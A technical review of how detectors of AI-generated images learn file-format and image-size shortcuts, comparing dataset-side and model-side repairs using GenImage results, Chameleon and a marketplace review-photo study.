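# Repairing the data or repairing the model when an image classifier learns file format

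## Format shortcuts and the two kinds of repair

A research group trains a classifier to tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures, using several thousand of each. The photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are PNGs. The classifier scores almost perfectly on other pictures from the same collection, largely because it has learned to tell JPEG from PNG.

The mismatch is common. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tabulated six datasets that researchers use to build such classifiers, known as detectors. In all six, the generated pictures were PNGs, which keep every pixel exactly. In five, the photographs were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space. In the sixth, most of the photographs had been JPEGs before being resized and saved as PNGs. The pattern partly reflects how pictures are made, since cameras mostly write JPEGs and generators often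 output PNGs. But social networks usually compress what people upload, as *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) notes, and a detector that associates JPEG compression with real photographs will then label a generated picture as real. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, also point out the opposite error, in which the detector labels an uncompressed photograph as fake.

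A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with what the classifier should recognise. A format signal is a trace left by storing or processing an image, such as its codec (the compression method), compression quality, size or watermark. Format signals are harmless unless they correlate with the label, in which case the classifier can use them as shortcuts.

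The usual account of shortcuts comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned these positions. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call the same-layout pictures an i.i.d. test set (independent and identically distributed, meaning that the same process produced the training and test data). A randomly held-out split of any dataset is also an i.i.d. test set. Pictures with a new layout form an out-of-distribution test. The i.i.d. test could not show that the network had learned position instead of shape,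 because position, shape and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer on it.

A shortcut can be repaired in the dataset or in the model. Dataset-side repair changes the training images, or how often each one appears in training, until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For the stars and moons, this would mean scattering them across the frame. Model-side repair changes the inputs a model receives, its training objective, its weights or its scores so that it uses the shortcut less. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have used the position shortcut. But neither repair would stop a network from counting white pixels. When a repair removes one shortcut and the classifier relies on another instead, the outcome is called relocation. Geirhos and colleagues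 retell a well-known example from outside image recognition. Amazon developed a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could still infer gender from details such as the names of all-women colleges.

### What compression and resizing leave in the pixels

File format matters more for detectors of generated images than for most classifiers. A good object recogniser can still identify a cow in a compressed photograph. But generated images often look real, so a detector has to rely on faint low-level traces. Ricker and colleagues observe that compression and resizing leave or alter traces at the same level.

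A JPEG encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from flat to very fine. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and stores the result rounded to a whole number. The decoder multiplies each stored number by the same step size. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 3.7, which is stored as 4 and decoded as 40. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

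Because the encoder rounds each block separately, it leaves faint seams every eight pixels. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), an overview of image forensics, describes this grid as distinctive and easy to detect. Rounding also leaves the coefficients clustered at multiples of the step.

Saving the decoded image again does not bring the lost values back. Suppose the second save uses a step of 7. Coefficients that the first save left at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 now land at 0, 7, 21, 28, 42, 49 and 63. Nothing lands at 14, 35 or 56, which an image compressed only once with a step of 7 would fill. Decoders round pixels to whole numbers between the two saves, which blurs the gaps a little. An analyst who finds such gaps can infer that the image was compressed before and estimate the earlier step. If both saves use the same table, the histogram shows very little, though *A New Benchmark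 and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) reports that some traces remain detectable even then. A later save that compresses more heavily than the earlier one usually damages the earlier marks so much that many forensic tools stop working.

Resizing leaves its own traces in an image. Software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, and at a fixed ratio the weights repeat at regular intervals. In the simplest case, where the image is doubled in size, every second pixel is the exact average of its neighbours. The old block grid also survives at a new spacing, so enlarging a JPEG by half turns its 8-pixel grid into a 12-pixel one. Later compression weakens these patterns, especially at low quality, but *Resampling detection of recompressed images via dual-stream convolutional neural network* (2019) describes a network that still detects them. Bianchi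 and Piva (2012), in *Reverse engineering of double JPEG compression in the presence of image resizing*, estimated both the resize factor and the quality of the first compression from an image that had been compressed, resized and compressed again.

Every file has an encoding history, the sequence of compressions and resizes it has been through, and giving all files the same final encode equalises only the last step. If JPEG photographs and PNG generated images go through the same encoder, both come out as JPEGs, but the photographs have been compressed twice and the generated images once. Grommelt and colleagues make the same objection to a popular training technique, compressing random images at random qualities. It makes the two classes' ranges of quality more similar, but the photographs still go through one more compression than the generated images.

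Images with the same format and dimensions can still differ by class in their compression settings. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 2,000 faces, half of them photographs and half generated, all saved as 1024 by 1024 pixel JPEGs. When a reviewer asked about compression, they examined 250 files from each class. All the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared another, so a program could separate the classes in that sample using only the file headers. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a recipe that would have prevented this by saving every image through the same path, with byte-identical quantisation tables. The paper's claim that detectors must then rely on semantic or structural cues instead of format statistics is too strong for any photograph that had already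 been a JPEG.

*Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis* (Mandala, 2026) gives some evidence of how much of an image's file history survives when every image is re-saved in the same format. In CASIA v2.0, a collection of authentic and doctored photographs, 60% of the doctored images are TIFF files and none of the authentic ones are, so labelling every TIFF as doctored gives an AUROC of 0.80. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive image scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) Mandala re-encoded all 12,614 images as JPEGs at quality 95 and trained a classifier on features that mostly record how an image responds to further compression. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.835 when the images were re-encoded at quality 85.

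Part of that performance is legitimate, because pasting a piece of one JPEG into another mixes two compression histories, and Mandala's goal is to detect such mixtures. The numbers don't show how much of the performance comes from these mixtures and how much from any remaining traces of the TIFF files' different compression history. The drop between quality 95 and quality 85 is more informative because the picture content hardly changed. Most of what the classifier lost was probably compression history that was still readable after saving at quality 95.

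### The two aims in symbols

Write Y for the label, F for the format signal, X for the image and f(X) for the classifier's score.

Dataset-side repair aims at independence between format and label in the training data:

P(F | Y = real) = P(F | Y = generated).

Reweighting the images is an alternative to re-encoding that leaves the files unchanged. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) gives each image the weight P(Y)P(F) / P(Y, F), where Y is the label and F is the format. This is the frequency the image's combination of label and format would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. In a set of 10,000 images, half real and half generated, where format matches the label for 9,900, each matching image gets a weight of about 0.505 and each of the 100 exceptions gets a weight of 50. The exceptions then count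 for as much as the other 9,900 images together, which shows why Makar and colleagues warn that reweighting alone gives unstable estimates. If there are no exceptions, as when every generated picture is a PNG, reweighting cannot break the link between label and format, and somebody has to make new files.

Model-side repair tolerates the correlation. F still predicts Y in the data, and the aim is a score that does not respond to F. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this by comparing two versions of one image that differ only in the unwanted factor:

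f(X(F = JPEG)) = f(X(F = PNG)).

For most unwanted factors, nobody has the same image both with and without the factor. File format is easier to test because anyone can save a PNG as a JPEG and compare the classifier's scores on the two files, although no one can turn a JPEG back into the file it would have been without compression.

Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that can be tested without paired versions of each image. In detection the label causes the image, because a camera or a generator produced the pixels. The condition is then that the score f(X) and the format F are independent given the label Y. Among real photographs, JPEGs and PNGs should receive the same distribution of scores, and the same should hold among generated pictures. If format matches the label 99% of the time, even a flawless detector that ignores format will produce scores that correlate with it, so forcing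 scores to be independent of format overall would make the detector less accurate. A detector can also meet the correct condition and still depend on format, because format may raise some photographs' scores and lower others' while the overall distribution stays the same.

The distinction between the two repairs is partly a convention. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, draws it in nearly the same way as this report: dataset methods remove the correlation, while model methods leave it in the data and keep the model from learning it. The survey counts reweighting as a model method because it leaves the images unchanged. Judged by its aim, reweighting is a dataset method, because it changes the mixture that the classifier learns from. The two repairs can also be combined. Makar and colleagues reweight the data and also penalise the network when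 its internal representation differs between values of the unwanted factor.

Many detectors build on a frozen encoder, a pretrained network whose weights stay unchanged while a small classifier learns from its outputs. UnivFD, one of the detectors that Ricker and colleagues test, is a single linear layer on top of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Cleaning the detector's training images changes only what that linear layer learns, so any format traces in the encoder's outputs remain.

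### An example with three cues

In an example with invented figures, half the training images are real and half are generated, and each image carries three cues. The codec matches the label 99% of the time, traces of earlier processing match it 94%, and a true trace of the generator matches it 85%. The cues are independent within each class.

The best classifier for such data gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the cue's rate of agreement with the label. The weights are 4.60 for the codec, 2.75 for earlier processing and 1.73 for the generator trace. The classifier adds a weight when its cue points to "generated" and subtracts it when the cue points to "real". It calls the picture generated if the total is positive and real if it is negative. The codec outweighs the other two cues together, whose weights sum to 4.48. If somebody saves a generated picture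 as a JPEG and both other cues correctly point to "generated", the total is −0.12, and the classifier calls the picture real with about 53% confidence.

Either kind of repair can remove the cues one at a time. A dataset-side repair would scramble the codec until it agrees with the label half the time, which makes its weight ln(1), or zero. A model-side repair would leave the agreement at 99% and set the weight to zero directly. Both repairs lead to the same decisions. The last column of the table refers to files on which neither the codec nor earlier processing is related to the label, while the generator trace is as reliable as before.

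| Cues in use | Cue that decides | Accuracy on a held-out split | Accuracy when format is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codec, earlier processing, generator trace | Codec | 99% | 50% |
| Earlier processing, generator trace | Earlier processing | 94% | 50% |
| Generator trace | Generator trace | 85% | 85% |

The held-out score falls by 14 points while the classifier goes from useless to fairly good at its intended task. A team choosing among the three models by held-out score would keep the worst one.

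The failure in the middle row is harder to detect because the repair did remove the classifier's reliance on the codec. Swapping PNG for JPEG does not change the score, so any check aimed at the codec finds no problem. But the classifier now relies on cues from earlier processing and is still guessing on neutral files. Either kind of repair can remove one cue and leave another in this way, and the 94% score does not reveal it.

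Real networks may well do worse than this ideal classifier, which at least gives the generator trace its proper weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that the standard training loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, so a network that has learned to rely on the codec may never learn the generator trace.

AUROC shows the progress in the middle row that accuracy misses. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, here a total of zero, whereas AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images. On the neutral files, the three classifiers have AUROCs of about 0.59, 0.68 and 0.85 (counting ties as half). AUROC picks up the progress because some pairs of images have the same codec and processing, and for those pairs the generator trace determines which image scores higher.

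The format of the test files can also change AUROC. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one training-free detector gained 0.022 AUROC when the test images were heavily JPEG-compressed. The photographs were already JPEGs and the generated pictures were PNGs, so the compression harmed the photographs less. When both classes were first encoded as JPEGs at quality 95, the gain shrank to 0.011, and almost all of that came from a single generator, BigGAN. Singh and colleagues' best single detector scored 0.996 on the faces with the telltale quantisation tables but 0.456 on 80 screenshots, a result they could not distinguish from chance. The detector may have lost a compression cue, or it may have failed on a new kind of image. Re-encoding both classes of faces identically and scoring them again would help to decide between these explanations, but Singh and colleagues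 had not done so.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits test sets in which positives are rare. Precision is the share of flagged images that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags. The chance level for PR-AUC equals the share of positives in the test set. With 30 generated images among those 80 screenshots, a random score would get a PR-AUC of about 0.375, while always answering "real" would be right 62.5% of the time. A repair that drops files from one class changes both baselines, so PR-AUC before and after the repair is not directly comparable.

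## JPEG and image size in the GenImage dataset

Much of the evidence that detectors learn file format comes from *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that combines the 1.33 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition, with 1.35 million generated pictures. Eight generators made these pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, mostly given as short text prompts, so both halves of the dataset show the same kinds of objects. But the photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, most around 450 to 550 pixels on each side, while the generated pictures are PNGs, and each generator has one fixed output size.

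| Output size in pixels | Generators |
|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | BigGAN |
| 256 × 256 | ADM, GLIDE, VQDM |
| 512 × 512 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wukong |
| 1024 × 1024 | Midjourney |

The dataset has eight subsets, one per generator, each with its own photographs. In the standard test, a detector trains on one subset and classifies images from all eight. Zhu and colleagues' baseline, a common convolutional network called ResNet-50, was at least 98.8% accurate on the generator it had trained on and usually much worse on the others. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it scored 98.2% on Wukong but 54.9% on Midjourney, where guessing would score about 50%.

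Zhu and colleagues also degraded the test images to imitate what happens to pictures online. JPEG compression at quality 65 cut the Stable Diffusion 1.4 detector's accuracy to 51.9%, while a fairly strong blur left it at 97.9%. They treated the drop as a weakness that better preprocessing could fix. But blurring also removes a lot of fine detail, so lost detail alone doesn't easily explain why compression lowered accuracy so much more.

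### Two compression tests

Grommelt and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 detectors with the original code, got similar results, and then compressed the test images in steps. Quality 95 is a light setting, close to the quality of 96 that most ImageNet photographs already have, but it reduced average accuracy over all 64 pairings of training and test generator to 53.91%. Almost all the errors were generated pictures classified as real. If the detectors classified every photograph correctly, they caught only about 8% of the generated pictures. Under the same assumption, Zhu and colleagues' average of 66.9% on the original files corresponds to catching about a third.

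Grommelt and colleagues ran a second test, on photographs alone, to rule out the possibility that compression had simply erased the traces left by the generators. They used the detector trained on Midjourney and FFHQ, a collection of faces stored as 1024 by 1024 pixel PNGs. The detector classified 80.45% of the PNGs as real. That share rose to 94.84% when they saved the same photographs as JPEGs at quality 95, to 98.93% at quality 90 and to 100% at quality 60. Real photographs contain no generator traces, so the loss of such traces cannot explain the rise. FFHQ's photographs are also the same size as Midjourney's pictures, so the effect of compression outweighed any size cue, which would have favoured "generated".

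The FFHQ test does not show where the detector picked up this association. A network might lean towards "real" on compressed images even if compression did not differ by class in its training data, for instance because compression removes sharp detail that resembles a generator's noise. A more direct test is to train new detectors on files whose compression does not differ by class.

### Matching the compression

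For the repaired training set, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed an equal number of generated pictures at the same quality. They left the photographs as they were, which avoided compressing them again. Each class therefore has one known JPEG save, although ImageNet's photographs came from the web and some may have been compressed before.

The table gives average accuracy over all pairings of generators.

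| JPEG quality of the test images | Trained on the original files | Trained on quality-96 files |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

The network and the source of the images stayed the same, so most of the gain probably comes from removing the mismatch. Before the repair, the detector trained on BigGAN classified every picture as real at quality 95. Afterwards, its performance barely changed down to quality 60. The averages still fall as compression gets heavier, and some of that drop is probably unavoidable because heavy compression erases generator traces. The photographs in these tests had also been compressed twice, unlike those used in training.

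This is asymmetric re-encoding, since only the generated pictures go through a new encoder. The repaired detectors never train on an uncompressed file, so in their later tests Grommelt and colleagues compressed PNG test files at quality 96 before scoring them. Those results don't show how the detectors would handle native PNGs, and asymmetric re-encoding of marketplace review photographs produced a classifier that failed on native files.

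All eight subsets pair JPEG photographs with generated PNG images, so a detector that simply separated JPEG from PNG should have worked on every generator. To the surprise of Grommelt and colleagues, the original detectors did not, and removing the mismatch slightly improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators.

Grommelt and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that, without the shortcut, a network may have to learn generator traces that survive resizing and other changes. The second is that diffusion models trained on JPEGs imitate compression artefacts, and the original detectors may have learned to tell real artefacts from one generator's imitations, which would help little with another generator. The original detectors may also have relied on a combination of cues, such as no compression together with a particular image size.

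### Image size

ResNet-50 takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, so software first resizes every image. A typical ImageNet photograph shrinks by about half, while a 256-pixel picture from GLIDE hardly changes, and a detector can pick up the different traces this leaves. Resizing also squashes photographs that are not square, but not the generated pictures, which are all square. Cropping instead of resizing would still leave a cue to the original size, because objects tend to look bigger in a crop from a larger image.

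To find out whether detectors used image size, Grommelt and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs of different sizes. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel pictures classified most photographs correctly but did badly on very small ones, with sides of 100 to 150 pixels. The ADM detector did worse on photographs near or slightly above 256 pixels, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend. Stable Diffusion's pictures are about as large as most ImageNet photographs, so size does little to distinguish them. Some size ranges contained very few photographs, so the overall trends are more reliable than the result for any single range.

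All of these detectors had already been through the JPEG repair. The original detectors were nearly perfect on photographs of every size because they could recognize photographs by their JPEG traces, so the test could not have detected a size effect in them. If the repaired detectors had switched from relying on JPEG traces to relying on size, that would produce this pattern. But the original detectors may have used size all along, with the JPEG traces masking its effect. Testing the original detectors on uncompressed photographs of many sizes would help distinguish these possibilities.

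Some evidence suggests that the original detectors already used image size. When Grommelt and colleagues ordered the generators by output size, detectors tended to do better on generators whose images were close in size to those of the training generator. But Zhu and colleagues' figures contain clear exceptions. ADM, GLIDE and VQDM all produce 256-pixel images. A detector trained on ADM scored 97.1% on GLIDE, but one trained on VQDM scored only 60.1% on GLIDE and 50.7% on ADM. Detectors transferred well among the three 512-pixel generators, but Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the generators' similar designs.

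Grommelt and colleagues then matched size as well as compression, but only for the 512-pixel generators, for which ImageNet had enough photographs of similar size. They drew photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels from all eight subsets and added an equal number of generated pictures, balanced within each ImageNet category. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. They also cropped each training image to 450 pixels before shrinking it to 224, so that every image shrank by the same factor. At test time they resized each image to 512 pixels before cropping and shrinking it in the same way.

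The next table gives average accuracy across all eight generators, for ResNet-50 and for Swin-T, a transformer network.

| Training generator | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, repaired | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16% | 83.90% | 74.14% | 85.90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27% | 83.39% | 74.93% | 86.80% |
| Wukong | 71.61% | 80.93% | 73.20% | 84.80% |
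| Average | 71.68% | 82.74% | 74.09% | 85.83% |

Both networks gained more than 11 points with under a quarter of the training data. The JPEG repair alone had made only a marginal difference across generators, so most of the gain probably came from the size step. But that step combines both kinds of repair. It changes the dataset by selecting photographs of similar size, and it changes the model's inputs in both training and testing through new cropping and resizing. The results do not separate the two contributions.

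Accuracy fell slightly on generators with the same output size as the training generator. For detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, accuracy on Wukong fell from about 98% to about 91%, and Grommelt and colleagues conclude that the shared size had inflated the earlier score. The high remaining accuracy fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that detectors transfer between these generators because their designs are similar.

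Image size may not account for all 7 points either, because the repaired detectors had also lost the JPEG cue and trained on fewer images. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, cutting the number of generated training images from 162,000 to 16,000 lowered accuracy on images from the same generator from 99.9% to about 97%. The repaired set had about 37,500 generated images, so the smaller training set probably explains no more than two or three of the 7 points.

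Grommelt and colleagues name other differences that remain after their repair. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a large collection of web images, while the detectors' photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector could learn to distinguish the two collections by style. Some generators also add a hidden fingerprint to their output, which a detector could learn without getting better at detecting images from other generators. Grommelt and colleagues recommend training each detector on the same photographs the generator was trained on, with nearly equal distributions of compression and size for real and generated images.

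### Random compression as a partial repair

An older defence is to compress training images at random. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 on 720,000 images, half of them from the generator ProGAN, and tested it on 11 generators. During training they compressed each image, real or generated, with 50% probability, at a quality drawn evenly from 30 to 100.

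With this augmentation, average precision (a ranking score similar to PR-AUC) rose from 72.2 to 87.8 on the generator BigGAN and from 67.0 to 97.5 on the generator GauGAN. It fell from 93.6 to 78.1 on SAN, a model that sharpens low-resolution images and leaves traces only in fine detail.

Grommelt and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit came from weakening the JPEG shortcut. A simplified version of GenImage shows why the shortcut does not disappear. Suppose that all the photographs are JPEGs at quality 96 and all the generated pictures are uncompressed. The augmentation then produces four groups of equal size:

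- photographs with one save, at quality 96
- photographs with a second save at a random quality
- generated pictures with no compression
- generated pictures with one save at a random quality

Every uncompressed file is still a generated image, and a file saved once at JPEG quality 96 is almost always a photograph. A detector that used only these two signs and guessed on all other files would be right 75% of the time. It would do better if it could also distinguish photographs compressed twice from generated images compressed once.

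Training on compressed images can also make a detector robust to compression without making it better at recognising unfamiliar generators. Zhu and colleagues trained Wang and colleagues' detector, which used random compression and blur, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It scored 97.3% on test images compressed at quality 65, compared with 51.9% for the plain ResNet-50. But it averaged 64.2% across the eight generators, below the plain network's 72.1%.

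Wang and colleagues' test collection may also contain a format shortcut. Singh and colleagues found a different quantisation table for each class in a set of 2,000 faces, which appear to come from that collection.

### Format and size in later studies

Training-free detectors score images with an existing network and never see labelled examples, so they cannot learn GenImage's mismatch, but it can still distort their test results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, the June 2026 audit in which compression seemed to help detection, tested four versions of a detector that uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. This network reduces each image to a compact form and rebuilds it. A second network then measures how much the image changed, which is usually less for generated pictures than for photographs.

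Compression appeared to help only one version. When the audit used a different network to measure the change, AUROC fell from 0.825 on the original files to 0.776 at quality 50. With the first network and images at their native resolution, AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.693.

After all the files were re-encoded at quality 95, the remaining benefit came mostly from BigGAN, where AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.979 under heavy compression. BigGAN's pictures are the smallest in GenImage, and this version of the detector enlarges them fourfold before scoring them. With format roughly equalised, the remaining anomaly came mainly from image size. Re-encoding changed the overall scores on uncompressed test images by at most 0.010, so a team that compared only those scores would have concluded that format hardly mattered.

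Similar mismatches exist outside GenImage. In *Combating Dataset Misalignment for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Real World*, Choi, Jung and Woo (2025) examined widely used benchmarks in which the two classes had been encoded or processed differently. They found that detectors relied too much on compression and gave biased predictions on images from the web. Aligning the classes made detectors more robust, and Choi and colleagues recommend adding pretrained image encoders for further gains.

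Researchers now often check for format effects, but some of the checks are weak. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still uses JPEG photographs and PNG generated images in its main experiments. As a check, it trains a new detector only on PNGs and reports consistently high performance on PNGs and on JPEGs at qualities 95 and 75. This is good evidence that the method can work without the format mismatch, but the detectors in the main experiments were trained with the mismatch and may still have used it.

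*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed collections of photographs. Comparing these results shows directly whether a detector's score depends on the photographs' format, although the collections may also differ in content.

Image size gets less attention than JPEG compression. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) re-saved every GenImage test file at JPEG quality 95 but left the size differences in place. Pandey trained one detector only on photographs and copies of them passed through an autoencoder. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of photographs, it flagged 84% of BigGAN's images, even though BigGAN has no autoencoder. Pandey suggests resolution as one possible reason.

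Pandey also found a much stronger size shortcut in Chameleon, a benchmark of web images meant to be harder than GenImage. All 14,863 of its photographs are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated pictures is. Labelling images of any other width as generated would catch 99.99% of the generated pictures without mislabelling any photographs.

To repair Chameleon, Pandey cropped and resized each generated picture to the dimensions of a randomly chosen photograph and saved it as a JPEG. This removes the size cue, but the resizing and compression could make generated pictures harder to detect. Pandey therefore made a control version, resizing each picture by the same factor and saving it as a JPEG but keeping its original shape.

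SimLBR, a detector trained on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures, detected 84.0% of the generated pictures in the original benchmark and 75.8% in the repaired one. Based on the control, processing accounts for 5.8 points of this 8.2-point drop, and the loss of the size cue and the cropped content accounts for only 2.4. Grommelt and colleagues had no such control for the 7-point drop on Wukong.

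How researchers match image sizes can also change which detector looks better. Synthbuster, another benchmark, pairs generated pictures with camera photographs more than 4,000 pixels wide. When Pandey shrank the photographs to the size of the generated pictures, the detector trained only on photographs and their copies caught 4.4 percentage points more of the generated pictures than SimLBR. When Pandey cropped the photographs to that size instead, the same detector caught 9.7 points fewer than SimLBR. Shrinking changes a photograph's fine detail, while cropping keeps the detail but shows only a small part of the scene. Aligned pairs avoid this choice because each generated image starts from a real one and keeps its size.

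## Re-encoding versus feature removal in marketplace review photographs

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how a repaired detector handles native files and compares cleaning the images with changing the detector. The GenImage experiments did neither. The study used photographs that shoppers attach to product reviews on an online marketplace. Platforms approve refunds based on such photographs, and each fake in the study cost about four cents to generate.

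### The photographs and the detector

The collection contains 169,751 real photographs from public reviews. All of them arrived as WebP files, a newer alternative to JPEG, because the service that hosted them had re-encoded them. The 16,776 generated pictures came from ten generators, including models from the FLUX, GPT Image and Nano Banana families. For each picture, a generator received one real review photograph as a reference and a prompt designed to imitate a shopper's snapshot, sometimes with glare, a hand or a damaged product. Kuturin and colleagues stored the results as JPEGs at quality 85, so a JPEG in this collection is always a generated picture, whereas in GenImage it was always a photograph.

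No product appears in both the training and test images, and each generated picture is placed in the same set as the product in its reference photograph. This prevents the detector from scoring well by remembering products, but not by using file format, which matches the label equally well in both sets. Of the 37,312 test images, 3,426 are generated, so random scoring would give a PR-AUC of about 0.092.

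The detector gives a small trained classifier two descriptions of each image. For the first, it shrinks the image's shorter side to 336 pixels, crops a square from the centre and passes the result to PE-Core-336, a frozen encoder trained to match images with text. The second consists of 44 hand-designed forensic features computed from the centre of the image at its original resolution. Of these, 32 measure how the image's variation is spread between coarse and fine detail, and the other 12 summarise what remains after three filters remove the smooth content.

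Forensic features like these respond directly to compression. Kuturin and colleagues considered the encoder "nearly blind to codec traces", so they expected their model-side repair, switching off the 44 features, to fix the format shortcut.

### Re-encoding one class

The detector trained on the files as collected reached a PR-AUC of 0.9999 on the test images. Kuturin and colleagues then saved the generated test pictures as WebP at quality 80 and left the photographs unchanged. PR-AUC fell to 0.7254, and the share of generated pictures the detector could catch at 95% precision from 100% to 34%.

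The drop might have occurred only because compression erased the generators' traces. As a control, Kuturin and colleagues ran five public detectors on the same files. The detectors' PR-AUC changed by at most 0.07, and sometimes rose. But the best detector started at only 0.300, so their scores had little room to fall.

A second version of the team's own detector, trained on the same mismatched files, used the encoder DINOv3-L, which learned from images without captions or labels. It lost only 0.032 and could still catch 81.6% of the generated pictures at 95% precision. The re-encoded pictures must therefore have kept some cue that separates them from the photographs, but the PE-Core detector had relied on format instead.

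*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) reports a similar association in two other detectors, both trained on real images with WebP traces. Both detectors' scores for "fake" dropped sharply as WebP compression of 500 Stable Diffusion pictures increased.

For their first repair, Kuturin and colleagues re-encoded the generated training pictures as WebP at quality 80 and copied the photographs unchanged. This is asymmetric re-encoding, which Grommelt and colleagues did with JPEG. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on test images prepared the same way, so the repair had worked by the usual held-out measure.

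A hand check on a few dozen files suggested that the detector was responding to re-encoding. It flagged none of 15 photographs as delivered by the hosting service, but it labelled photographs as fake once the team had put them through its own re-encoder. It gave re-encoded generated pictures a probability above 0.99 of being fake. For the original JPEGs of the same pictures, the median probability was 0.008, and the detector caught 5 of 20.

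The full test set confirmed that the detector failed on native files. The median probability of "fake" for a native generated picture was 0.0004. The detector caught 24.7% of these pictures at the threshold chosen on validation data, and its PR-AUC was 0.6732.

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had changed from WebP versus JPEG to "our re-encoder vs. everything else". Both classes were now WebP files, but the hosting service had encoded the photographs and the team had encoded the generated pictures. A generated picture that had never gone through the team's encoder lacked the trace that the detector had learned to use. The held-out score had not revealed this relocation of the shortcut.

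A later, larger run supports only part of that description. Kuturin and colleagues took 1,500 photographs and 1,500 generated pictures from the native test files and put each image through each of eight encoding histories. The detector from the first repair changed its decision under at least one history for 59.0% of all images and for 97.5% of the generated ones. Since half the images were photographs, it must have changed its decision for about 20.5% of those. Four of the eight histories end in a WebP save at quality 80, so if the detector labelled every re-encoded photograph as fake, nearly all the photographs should have changed class.

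The detector also ranked the two classes well when both had gone through WebP at quality 80, with a PR-AUC of 0.986 where chance was 0.5, so it had learned more than the trace of one encoder. These figures suggest that it usually classified a picture as generated only if the picture had both traces of the team's encoder and some other difference from photographs. Native generated pictures have that other difference but lack the encoder traces.

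*Stay-Positive* (2025) describes how a detector could learn to require both generator traces and the absence of WebP traces, so that saving a generated picture as WebP would weaken the detector's score for it. Removing WebP photographs from the training data reduced that bias, but the detector could still combine generator traces with some other accidental cue.

### Re-encoding both classes

The second repair resized every photograph and generated picture to 1,200 pixels on the long side and saved it as WebP at quality 80. Kuturin and colleagues also switched off the 44 forensic features. The next table gives the PR-AUC of all three detectors. The re-encoded test set changes only the generated pictures for the first two detectors, but both classes for the third.

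| Detector | Native test files | Re-encoded test files |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the files as collected | 0.9999 | 0.7254 |
| First repair | 0.6732 | 0.9976 |
| Second repair | 0.8540 | 0.9792 |

Only the second repair does reasonably well on both native and re-encoded files. A team that looked at just one column would not choose it, because the unrepaired detector does best on native files and the first repair does best on re-encoded ones.

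On native generated pictures, the median probability of "fake" rose from 0.0004 after the first repair to 0.9999 after the second, and the share caught rose from 24.7% to 68.6%. The share of photographs wrongly flagged also rose, from 0.15% to 0.76%.

### Separating the two repairs

The second repair changed the dataset and the model together. To find out which change had helped, Kuturin and colleagues trained detectors with all four combinations, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the mean PR-AUC on native files and the standard deviation across seeds.

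| | Only generated images re-encoded | Both classes re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| With the 44 features | 0.680 ± 0.016 | 0.892 ± 0.007 |
| Without the 44 features | 0.716 ± 0.028 | 0.857 ± 0.003 |

The main effect of a change is its average effect across both settings of the other change. For symmetric encoding it is

(0.892 + 0.857) / 2 − (0.680 + 0.716) / 2 ≈ 0.176.

For removing the features it is

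(0.716 + 0.857) / 2 − (0.680 + 0.892) / 2 ≈ 0.000.

The interaction measures how far the effect of the features depends on the encoding. It is half the difference between what the features add in each column:

[(0.892 − 0.857) − (0.680 − 0.716)] / 2 ≈ 0.036.

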